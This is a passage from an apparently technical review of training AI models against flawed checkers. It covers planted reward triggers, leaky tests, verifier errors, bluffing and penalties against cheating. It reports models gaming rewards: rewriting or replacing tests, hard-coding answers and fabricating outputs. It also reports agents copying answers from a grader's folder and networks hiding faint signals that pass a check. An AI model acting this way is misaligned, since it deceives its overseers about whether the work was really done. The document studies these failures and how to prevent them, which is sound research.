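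The evidence for them is limited because every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. "Rare" here therefore means about one in twenty, and the experiment did not test tricks that a model tries once in 10,000 attempts. The pattern was also less consistent for single words, the kind of trigger that caused the most dramatic collapse.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When the checker accepted the programming word only half the time, the models never exploited it. When it accepted the word 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the first result to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity comes from the exact checker, so it can't depend on how often the faulty one accepts the word. A more likely reason is that correct answers always passed, so once a model was right more than half the time, answering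 correctly earned more reward on average than using the trigger.

The same error can also affect models differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the programming word, so it trained as if the checker were sound. But it collapsed under most versions of the approximate-answer fault, which had only held the base models back.

### Leaky tests that did little damage

Zhang's coding experiment used naturally occurring errors, and Zhang preregistered the main questions and the analysis before collecting the data. After 400 steps, the Qwen models trained with the original MBPP tests had collected 8.37 percentage points more reward than those trained with the extended tests. On exercises not used in training, the models trained with the original tests were 0.20 points behind. The upper confidence limit for that gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance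 as the largest acceptable loss.

Zhang then ran two other models for 800 steps to see whether the errors needed more time to spread, and found no growth in either. The result is firm for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B but weaker for Llama-3.2-1B, because the test would probably have missed a rise of four points over the Llama run.

Zhang predicted where the errors would occur with an audit that took little compute. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many of the passing ones failed the extended tests. The ranking of exercises by this count closely matched how rewarded errors were later distributed among them, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the exercises the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. A clean result was less reliable, since programs written during training exposed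 errors on 74 exercises where the audit had found none.

### Reconciling the two results

Short runs and small models can't fully explain Zhang's results, because Egashira and colleagues trained models of similar size, and under the approximate-answer fault almost every output was passing within about 50 steps.

A better explanation is that each planted trigger worked on every prompt, so rewarding the model for using it on one sum made the model more likely to use it on all the others. The MBPP errors had no such common element. A program that mishandles an empty list may pass one exercise's three tests, but writing it again doesn't help on the next exercise. Even within the largest single source of error, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. The toy-train task supports this explanation. Its fault was natural, but training still found it, and the same method,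 listing trains by name, works on every problem.

The growth condition supports the same conclusion. About 15% of the accepted programs in Zhang's main experiment failed the extended tests, well below the one-half threshold for the simplest case. On the leakiest exercises, nearly all of the accepted programs already failed them, so the share of errors had little room to rise. The comparison is rough because nobody has measured the leakage term for these models.

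This explanation leaves some of the disagreement unresolved, and it is still an inference because no experiment has put a general trigger and a set of unrelated test gaps into the same training setup. Only about half of the apparent checker errors in Zhang's experiment were real, so the models trained against fewer errors than the raw numbers suggest. The harm could also be concentrated in a few places. On held-out exercises with leaky tests, the Qwen models trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse than the other Qwen models, but the DeepSeek models trained on the original tests did 1.4 points better than their counterparts. Zhang treats both figures as exploratory. Unit tests also have general loopholes, such as tampering with the test files, but Zhang's models could only submit a program.

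### Seven faulty checkers beside an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar V, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit of the checker alone can predict what training will do. In the task, rules allow or block an AI agent's actions depending on features such as the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features those are and score every explanation against them.

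The researchers degraded this exact checker in seven ways. One version checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Another tested whether the cited features were sufficient to produce the decision, and a third tested whether they included the real causes. The others added random noise, confused related features, used an outdated set of rules, or used a language model to read the explanation.

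Before training, the researchers measured each checker's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They also recorded whether it was optimistic, meaning it scored explanations too highly on average. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps. Training with the exact checker raised the model's true score on new rule sets from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

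The sufficiency checker had a selection error of 0.208 and was optimistic. It could not detect padding, because adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. The model learned to cite about eight features when only three mattered, and its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. The checker that looked only for the real causes could not detect padding either, and the model exploited it in the same way. Like the planted triggers, padding is a single strategy that works on every prompt.

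The decision-only checker had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, yet the model did not learn to cheat. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so nearly every one got full reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Random noise weakened learning. The checker that confused related features did no noticeable harm. Neither did the language-model judge, although the judges in the previous section did.

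Selection error alone would have ranked these dangers wrongly. The heaviest random noise had a selection error of 0.308, worse than the sufficiency checker's, but a policy can't learn to trigger random noise. Forecasting also requires knowing whether the checker is optimistic and doing a short trial run to see how quickly the reward reaches its maximum. The trial run depends on the model, so auditing the checker alone is not quite enough.

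Arunkumar V and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, another model and different settings. The sufficiency checker did damage in all ten repetitions, clearly in seven, but the amount varied in ways they could not predict. Their audit is better at predicting the kind of failure than the amount of damage.

### When an unchecked answer pays

Some reward schemes accept certain errors by design. Suppose a model must decide whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it can supply an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm this. No finite set of tests can confirm the answer "correct", so a developer might give that answer a fixed reward. The model would then receive the reward even when the program is buggy.

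In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) ask when training teaches a model to bluff. Let b be the reward for the unchecked answer, r the reward for a confirmed bug, and v the fraction of the model's bug reports that the checker confirms. Bluffing with the unchecked answer always earns b, while an honest attempt earns v × r on average, so honesty should survive if v × r / b is greater than 1. One of their coding models began with v = 0.735, so r would have to be more than about 1.36 times b.

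This rule was tested on two coding models, on logic puzzles and on arithmetic problems where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run that started above 1 collapsed. Most runs that started below 1 did, but some close to the threshold recovered, because v rises as the model gets better at finding bugs. The model stays honest if v rises enough before bluffing replaces the honest attempts.

Bottman and Oblomkov isolated this effect in a control experiment by replacing the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, as often as the starting model would have earned the reward. Both rewards had the same expected value at the start, but only the checker's increased as the model improved. On the easier logic puzzles, with the ratio at 0.95, all four runs with the checker fell and then recovered, ending 68–85% honest, while all four with the lottery collapsed. Measuring average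 reward on the starting model could not have predicted this difference.

The full condition for a single update to increase honesty is

v × r / b > 1 + κ

with v now weighted toward the problems on which the model still gives both answers. The extra term κ comes from the programs that really are correct. Training rewards the answer "correct" on those, and some of that effect spills over to the buggy ones, much as shared features moved the threshold for Moya and colleagues. The spillover is strongest at the start and fades as the model becomes sure of the correct programs. Runs just above the threshold therefore dip toward bluffing before they recover, and on code honesty fell almost to zero first. A developer who judged such a run by its early steps would stop it for the wrong reason.

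Raising the reward for bugs only partly solves the problem, because the spillover can then make models reject correct programs. With the ratio at 3, the two coding models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. The exact thresholds also depend on the training method. Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and including it would have changed the thresholds.

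### How far this carries to large models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, and most of it from one family. Gupta and Joshi found that, of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several central results rest on a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. They found no training studies of checkers for agents that use tools to carry out long tasks.

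The reliance on Qwen matters because these models sometimes improve for reasons unrelated to the reward. A random reward has a J of zero and should teach nothing, yet it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A bad checker can therefore look harmless when tested with Qwen models. In other cases, Qwen models may overstate the danger. In Khalifa and colleagues' study, the two models that learned to cheat after seeing examples of cheating were both Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat.

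The studies in this section cover a somewhat broader range of models. Bottman and Oblomkov included a Phi model from Microsoft, as did Arunkumar V and colleagues, and Zhang used three model families. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and again saw delay, plateau and collapse with the same faults. This is decent evidence that the three patterns are not limited to Qwen or to very small models, but the setup is still far from a frontier model working as an agent.

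Greater ability could make training more or less likely to find the checker's errors. A stronger model solves more problems honestly, so correct outputs start with a larger share of the reward and accepted errors have less room to become common. It can also think of loopholes that a weaker model would never produce. GPT-5 mini did both on the toy-train tasks when it reasoned for longer. A trial with a small model can therefore miss an error that a large model will exploit, or reveal one that a large model would not need. The developer has to use the model it intends to train when measuring the initial frequency of a trigger, the success rate of honest attempts and the speed at which reward saturates.

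## Choosing where the checker sits

A developer who knows a checker's errors can still choose where to use it. The same test suite or judge can work in five places:

- In the reward, it sets what the component trains toward.
- As a penalty, it lowers the reward of outputs it flags, while another check supplies the rest of the reward.
- As a screen, it drops flagged outputs so that training ignores them.
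- As a gate, it tests the finished model before release.
- As a run-time filter, it blocks or corrects single outputs once the model is in use.

These placements differ mainly in how much the component can learn about the checker. In a run of 200 steps with 256 outputs each, a checker in the reward produces 51,200 verdicts, and training adjusts the policy to them at every step. A penalty reveals just as much. A screen reveals less because a dropped output has no effect on the policy, but any bad output it misses still earns full reward. The component learns nothing from a gate unless the developers retrain after a failure and try again. Repeated selection can then find the gate's errors too. A model whose weights no longer change can't learn anything lasting from a run-time filter, although an agent that sees a rejection and tries again can still learn from it within that run.

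### Penalties and screens

The most detailed comparison of penalties and screens used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews. A loophole in the environment let a program replace the function that tested it. The prompt named this function but did not mention that the model could replace it. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It learned to use the loophole after 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, and after 200 steps it was cheating on about 79% of test problems. In another 14% of its answers, it replaced the tests even though its solution was correct. The same training without the loophole produced almost no cheating.

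The researchers then added one of three detectors for cheating and used it as either a penalty or a screen, with three runs per setting. The first detector was exact, because they could run the real tests. The second was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The third was a language-model judge.

| Detector | Accuracy during training | Used as a penalty | Used as a screen |
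|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% cheating | 1 of 3 runs learned to cheat |
| Judge | About 50% | No run above 20% cheating | 2 of 3 runs learned to cheat |

Even the exact screen let a little cheating develop. A screen stops cheating from earning reward but does not discourage it, whereas a penalty makes it less likely. Correct programs that also replaced the tests still earned reward, so replacing tests kept becoming more common.

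Screens also become less effective as cheating spreads. Suppose a screen catches 90% of cheating programs and never drops an honest one. If one in ten passing programs cheats, about 1% of the programs left after screening will be cheating. If nine in ten cheat, almost half of the remaining programs will be. In one failed run, the screen was dropping more than half of all outputs, so the few cheating programs it missed had a large influence on a much smaller batch.

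However, penalties harmed learning more than screens did. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with a screen solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with a penalty (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). When the detector wrongly flags an honest program, the penalty discourages the model from writing any of that program's code.

A detector's accuracy did not predict how much cheating it allowed. When the researchers added random mistakes to the exact detector to lower its accuracy to 90%, one of the three penalty runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. The probe was less accurate but allowed no cheating. It may respond to early signs of cheating that the tests can't show, but with three runs per setting, this could also be luck. Most runs ended with either no cheating or a rate of 40–60%, so a single successful trial of a penalty or screen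 is weak evidence that it works.

In the runs where the model learned to cheat, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, while in the other runs it changed little. The researchers suspect that some of these models had learned to exploit the detector's flaws, but they had too few such runs to be sure. A model could learn to do this with any detector that affects its training.

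The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that using the loophole is acceptable and leaves this instruction out afterward. The aim is for the model to cheat only when it has permission. In some runs the model ended up cheating little, but in others it learned to cheat almost all the time, and the prompt that best prevented cheating also reduced accuracy the most. Khalifa and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with prompts that forbid tampering. The prompts suppressed cheating, but the share of puzzles the model really solved fell to zero under the stricter prompt and settled near 40% under the milder one.

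### How large a penalty must be

One of the penalty runs failed because cheating still earned more on average than failing honestly. A program earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests. The detector caught 90% of the cheats, which then lost the 3 points. A cheat therefore earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, while an honest failure earned 0.5.

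More generally, let R be the reward for passing, f the reward for an honest failure, and d the fraction of cheats that the detector catches. A penalty P makes cheating worse than failing, on average, if

P > (R − f) / d

With these numbers, P must exceed 3.33. The researchers suggest 4, which would lower a cheat's average reward to −0.1. P also has an upper limit if the detector wrongly flags some honest solutions. If it flags a fraction a of them, P must stay below (R − f) / a, or solving the problem will earn no more reward on average than failing. A detector that catches 90% of cheats but also flags half of the honest solutions leaves a range of only 3.33 to 6 for P.

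This calculation may explain a sharp change that Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found when they gave two small models a similar loophole. Their detector was a direction in the model's activations that separates sentences about taking shortcuts from matched sentences about doing the work properly. They reduced the reward of any program that scored above its group's average in this direction, and a coefficient set the size of the reduction. Phi-4-mini cheated on 84.0% of test problems with a coefficient of 1 and on 24.9% with a coefficient of 2. Larger values reduced cheating little further. By their formula, a coefficient of 1 leaves a flagged program up to half its reward, or 1.75 points, while a failing program that compiles gets 0.5. A coefficient of 2 makes the flagged program's reward zero or negative, so cheating no longer gets a higher reward than failing.

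A smaller penalty can be enough if honest success is common. Khalifa and colleagues cut the reward for cheating by only 25% to 75%, so cheating still earned more than failing, which earned nothing. Even so, cheating stayed below 20% and the model kept improving at the real task. When most attempts in a group solve the puzzle for a full point, a cheating attempt that earns 0.25 falls below the group's average.

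A partial penalty for cheating would probably fail on hard problems. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if one program in a group of eight cheats and the other seven fail, the cheating program's advantage is +2.65 whether it earns 1 point or 0.25. The penalty therefore has no effect in groups where cheating is the only way to earn anything.

### Cheating that fails, recedes and returns

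How often honest solutions earn reward also affects when cheating appears. In Wu and Tang's experiments, many programs tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but most attempts failed because the rewritten tests still rejected the program. After about ten steps the models turned to honest solutions, which seldom worked because the problems were too hard for them. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now with versions that always passed. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions. By the end, Phi-4-mini was cheating on 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%.

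Wu and Tang tested whether the models returned to cheating because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. They first switched to easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never returned to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer, still went back to cheating. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models started cheating again. A developer who sees early cheating stop should therefore check how often the model succeeds honestly before concluding that the problem is gone.

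Models don't always learn to exploit loopholes this easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in their checkers. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit these flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The smaller Qwen model that reached 79% could use the same loophole on every problem, which probably explains much of the difference.

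EleutherAI suspects that the model family also matters. After fine-tuning on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B used new kinds without being asked in about 25% of cases. Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%, although the two models found about the same number of exploits when prompted.

### Cheating inherited from examples

A model can also pick up cheating before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues prepared their models with 15,599 example solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. As developers commonly do, they used the checker as a screen and kept only the solutions that passed the tests, but the cheats passed too. Only 1.2% of the examples were cheats, but by Gupta and Joshi's count they led two of the six models to cheat heavily.

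Some of the other models might have cheated more if their training examples had included more cheats. Khalifa and colleagues also trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B, which had cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the original examples, reached about 80% with each of the three sets. Models generally began cheating sooner when more of the examples were cheats.

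The cheating also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, the share of passing programs that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for one coding model after both stages of training. These programs hard-coded answers to visible tests, so the model had learned something more general than how to alter the checker. A language model counted the cheating programs, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

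Removing every cheating example before training worked better than any later intervention. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of all. Screening is much safer before training than during reinforcement learning, because a fixed set of examples does not change in response to the screen. It requires an exact check of every example, but only once. A penalty needs a detector throughout training, though in this environment a quick comparison of files before and after each attempt was enough, since every cheat involved editing a file.

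### What the component can read and change

Most of the cheating described so far depended on write access, and taking that access away is usually simpler than training a model not to use it. Wu and Tang make the same point about their own method. They left the tests editable to study cheating, and a production system has no reason to do the same. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the model's solution in a file the model can edit and the checker in one it can only read. This prevents tampering but doesn't fix the checker's blind spots.

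Read access to the checker can also let an agent pass without doing the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents multi-step jobs such as searching logs and building data pipelines. In one task, an agent had to extract certain records from a 50 MB log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a folder belonging to the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, saw that it tested only whether the required files and numbers were present, and made the numbers up.

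Thaman then hardened the environments, for example by removing the grader's folder from the agent's file system. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, with no loss of task success. Without the folder, o3 solved the log task honestly. This is strong evidence that many agents cheat because exploits are readily available, and that these agents can do the work without them. But Thaman tested finished models, so the result doesn't show whether models trained in the hardened environments would find the remaining exploits.

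A model's training probably affects how often it exploits graders. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but V3, which was trained mainly on examples, exploited the graders in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

Developers can automate some of the hardening. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a loop of three language models. One tries to pass the checker without doing the task, another repairs any flaw this exposes, and a third confirms that the repaired checker still accepts a real solution. One round is rarely enough, because many tasks had several flaws and some attacks appeared only after a repair had blocked an easier one. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar loop that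 repaired 9 of 11 flawed coding tasks for only $3.60.

An agent's written reasoning is also useful evidence. In 72% of Thaman's exploit episodes, it contained an explicit rationale for the exploit. It may be best not to base the reward on this reasoning, because rewarding an agent for clean reasoning can make the reasoning less informative.

### Holding a check back for a gate

Leaving a check out of training entirely keeps a component from adapting to it. The closest thing to a gate in these studies is the exact score that Khalifa and colleagues kept out of the reward. It would easily have stopped the model that cheated in 96% of its answers.

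By then, however, the developers would have paid for the whole training run. A gate also has to test different things from the training checker, or both may miss the same problems. An expensive check, such as human review of a sample, is often best used as a gate, where it runs on one finished model instead of on thousands of outputs at every step.

### Filters that correct actions

A release gate judges the model as a whole, while a run-time filter judges each output. Control engineers use such filters, which they call shields or safety filters, to check the actions of robots before the motors carry them out. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 47 papers and found three ways of dealing with unsafe actions:

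- Replacement substitutes a safe action, such as an emergency manoeuvre.
- Projection finds the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed.
- Masking limits the policy's choice to safe actions from the start.

The filters in this survey may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. A filter uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to work out every state an action could lead to, and accepts the action only if there is a safe way to continue from each. As long as errors in the model and the sensor readings stay within known limits, the filter accepts no unsafe actions that a policy could learn to exploit. Filters for text offer no such guarantee, so a language model trained behind one could still learn to get past it.

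Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on a simulated drone with five learning algorithms. Policies trained without a filter kept breaking the safety limits even after their performance had levelled off, while filtered ones never broke them. Replacement produced the highest average reward and intervened least. Projection often left the drone at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remained for the next step. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that an unfiltered agent earned a reasonable reward but kept committing violations.

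### Policies that depend on their filter

A policy trained behind a filter may never learn to avoid the actions that the filter corrects. Suppose a filter limits a robot's speed to 1 metre per second. If the policy proposes 3, the robot moves at 1 and earns the same reward as if the policy had proposed 1. Training then does not favour the lower speed, and if the policy still proposes 3 when the filter is removed, the robot will move at 3.

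Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, reduce this dependence by subtracting a penalty from the reward, a chosen weight α times the square of the correction. Here, proposing 3 leads to a correction of 2 and a penalty of 4α, while proposing 1 brings no penalty. When Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of learning from corrected actions, penalising corrections gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and even a constant penalty helped.

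What happens to the filter after training determines whether the policy's dependence on it matters. An ideal filter prevents every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind such a filter can do as well as any safe policy, provided the same filter stays on in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats keeping the same filter in training and use as critical, because the policy learns strategies that avoid needless corrections.

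The newest results suggest that a learned filter can come close to this ideal. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 movable joints to walk while keeping clear of a person. With the filter on throughout, the robot had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. The filter was learned alongside the policy, so its outputs are estimates and the proof does not strictly apply to it.

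In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot that could work without a safety filter, because the filter takes computing time at every step. They trained a humanoid with the filter on and added a reward term for proposing safe actions. The physical robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. This shows that a policy can learn to do much of what a filter does, but removing the filter also removes its safety guarantee.

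Wu and Tang found a similar difference in language models when they used the shortcut direction in two ways. Using it as a penalty reduced Phi-4-mini's cheating to 24.9%. When they suppressed the direction while the model was writing its training outputs, the model still cheated on 72.3% of test problems. This is probably because suppression changed what the model wrote without making cheating less rewarding.

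### Adding the filter only after training

Developers can avoid dependence on the filter by training the policy without it and adding it later. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports that unfiltered policies on real robots spent 56% of the time in unsafe states. Adding the filter eliminated violations, and the policies completed about 80% of their tasks with or without it. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), the filter used an exact simulator to predict the results of each action. It raised safety by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, but no such exact predictor exists outside a simulation.

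The drawback is that the policy was not trained with the filter's corrections. It may keep choosing actions that the filter has to correct, which makes a robot's movements jerky. The corrections can also put the robot in situations that the policy's training did not cover. In the 2025 study, a filter that pushed the robot away from danger often left it in positions from which the policy could not recover. A filter that only slowed the robot along its planned path had a 51% higher success rate in simulation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same choice between a policy trained without the filter, which may never learn to be safe, and one trained with it, which may come to rely on it.

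None of these experiments compares all five placements with the same checker, so the table below combines evidence from different tasks. A system can also use more than one placement. For example, a coding system could use read-only tests for the reward, penalise any attempt to change them, and reserve its strictest check for a gate.

| Placement | What the component can learn about the checker | What it protects | What it costs |
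|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Any accepted error it produces often enough | Nothing by itself, since its job is to teach the task | Accepted errors earn reward |
| Penalty | Which cheats lose reward and which go unnoticed | Training, against kinds of cheating the detector recognises | False alarms discourage good outputs, and the detector may become less accurate |
| Screen | Which cheats get through | Training data, most reliably a fixed set of examples | Fewer examples to learn from, and more influence for missed cheats |
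| Gate | Nothing, unless developers retrain after a failure | Users, against a model that has adapted to its training checker | A failed model can waste a whole training run |
| Run-time filter only | Nothing lasting, once the weights are fixed | Users, against single bad outputs | A check on every output, and corrections the policy has not learned to handle |

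## Training the parts together across a checked interface

Many systems chain trained modules together, and a developer can place a check at the interface where one module passes its output to the next. For example, one module might report the signs of disease in an X-ray, and a second might grade the disease from that report. A doctor can check the report against the image. But if developers train both modules together to grade accurately, the report can stop meaning what it appears to mean and still pass this check.

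The training objective explains why. If m is the message that the first module sends, joint training typically minimises

task loss(m) + λ × check loss(m)

where the weight λ sets how much the check matters. The check constrains only some features of the message, such as whether each sign gets a probability above or below 50%. The task loss rewards any information that the second module can use. Training therefore favours small changes that the check barely registers and that help the second module, which learns to read them. Researchers call this information leakage.

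### A photograph hidden in a map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) describe an early case in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. They trained CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched examples, on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, another turned maps into photographs, and two more judged whether the results looked real. A cycle-consistency check required that a photograph turned into a map and back match the original. This was meant to force the map to show what was in the photograph.

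The rebuilt photographs were more accurate than the visible maps should have allowed. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof was reproduced perfectly, although the map showed that area as solid grey. Many photographs fit the same map because maps leave out details such as roof colours, so an ordinary map can't contain enough information to pass the check. The first network had added the missing detail to the map as a signal too faint to see, and the second had learned to rebuild the photograph from it.

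Adding fine-grained noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any stronger noise did. Ordinary JPEG compression of the map destroyed the rebuilt photograph. Smoother noise, which resembles the map's visible content, had little effect. The second network therefore relied mostly on the hidden signal.

The second network also became easier to steer. Chu and colleagues could add a faint signal to almost any map to make this network produce a photograph of their choice, and the signal they needed got weaker as training went on. The rule for comparing photographs never changed, but a fixed comparison is a much weaker check on the message when it scores the output of a network that is also being trained.

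### Concepts that carry more than their names

Concept bottleneck models make leakage easier to measure, because every part of the message has an intended meaning. A concept module predicts features that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour, and a label module predicts the species from those concepts alone. A user can read the concepts and correct any that are wrong. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compares three ways of training the two modules:

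- Independent training teaches the label module from the true concepts.
- Sequential training finishes the concept module first, then teaches the label module from its predictions.
- Joint training teaches both at once with a combined objective like the one above.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example of how joint training leaks information. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so these two concepts can't distinguish them. But the concept module can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs. The label module can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two probabilities.

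The concept module can leak the label with only a small increase in concept loss. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives both concepts a probability of 0.95 for every animal. The label module then has to guess, so its log loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Lowering one of the two probabilities to 0.90 raises the concept loss by ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05, and can reduce the label loss almost to zero. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 13. If the module lowers the probability only to 0.94, that threshold rises to about 65. A larger λ may thus only make the signal fainter, and a check that rounds each probability to yes or no will not detect it.

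In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by making the message very small. They trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, and also trained versions with only one concept each. If the message contained only that concept, the model should do about as well as one given the concept's true value. The table gives the root mean square error of the grade.

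| Training | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, any single concept predicted the overall grade almost as well as all ten together. The number labelled as one clinical sign had evidently become close to an estimate of the grade itself. The sequential and independent models had errors near those obtained with the true concept values, as they should. The joint result depends on λ, and Margeloiu and colleagues kept the value from the original study.

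Sequential training can leak information too. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a concept module to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither digit. They froze it and trained a second module to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concept module's two probabilities. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The probabilities reflected how closely each image resembled a four or a five, which helped to identify the digit. The second module learned to use this information even though nobody had trained the concept module to send it.

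In another of their experiments, joint training used much more of the spare capacity. The task was to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The third number determines the answer when the other two have different signs and has no effect otherwise. The true concepts alone therefore allow an AUC (the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case) of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept values also predicted the sign of the missing number. Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept did not reliably remove this information from the two named concepts.

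Leakage also makes corrections less useful. Setting "fur" to exactly 1 erases whatever the old probability encoded about cats and dogs, so the final prediction can get worse even though the user's correction was right.

Newer designs have not removed the problem. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as the extra information about the label that predicted concepts carry compared with the true concepts. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108, each from a single training run. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A leakage score near zero therefore does not prove that the predicted label depends on the concepts.

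### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model that can use nothing else will be inaccurate. On a bird identification task with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values in its message was 73.3% accurate, and its concept predictions were about as good as the first model's.

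The leaky model still responded well to corrections because training included an extra loss for wrong labels when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones. Without this loss, several leaky designs hardly improved when a user corrected their concepts. The loss also affected which inputs the label module relied on. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five most important inputs matched those in the independent model, compared with 2.0 without the loss. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.5.

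This is good evidence that developers can have accuracy and useful corrections together. It is less reassuring for someone who relies on the check as a safeguard. A doctor who confirms all 22 concepts has learned nothing about the other 500 values, any of which could encode a misleading shortcut from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a general problem of neural networks. Whether the leakage is acceptable depends on whether the concepts are meant to help users improve a prediction or to limit what can influence it.

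### Proofs that stay true when the network adapts

A check can also remain valid while a network trains against it if the check proves a property for every input in a defined set, as in certified training. The checker calculates bounds on the network's output for, say, every version of an image in which no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount, and training improves the worst case that the bounds allow. The checker is sound, meaning that its bounds may be wider than the true range of outputs but never narrower.

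Suppose a network's output must stay between −0.2 and 0.2 for every input x between −0.1 and 0.1. One network outputs x directly. Another computes 2x and x in separate units, then subtracts x from 2x to get the same output. Both networks meet the requirement, but a checker that uses interval arithmetic, the simplest bounding method, passes only the first. It calculates a range of −0.1 to 0.1 for the first network and −0.3 to 0.3 for the second, because it tracks each unit's range separately and so allows 2x to be at its highest while x is at its lowest.

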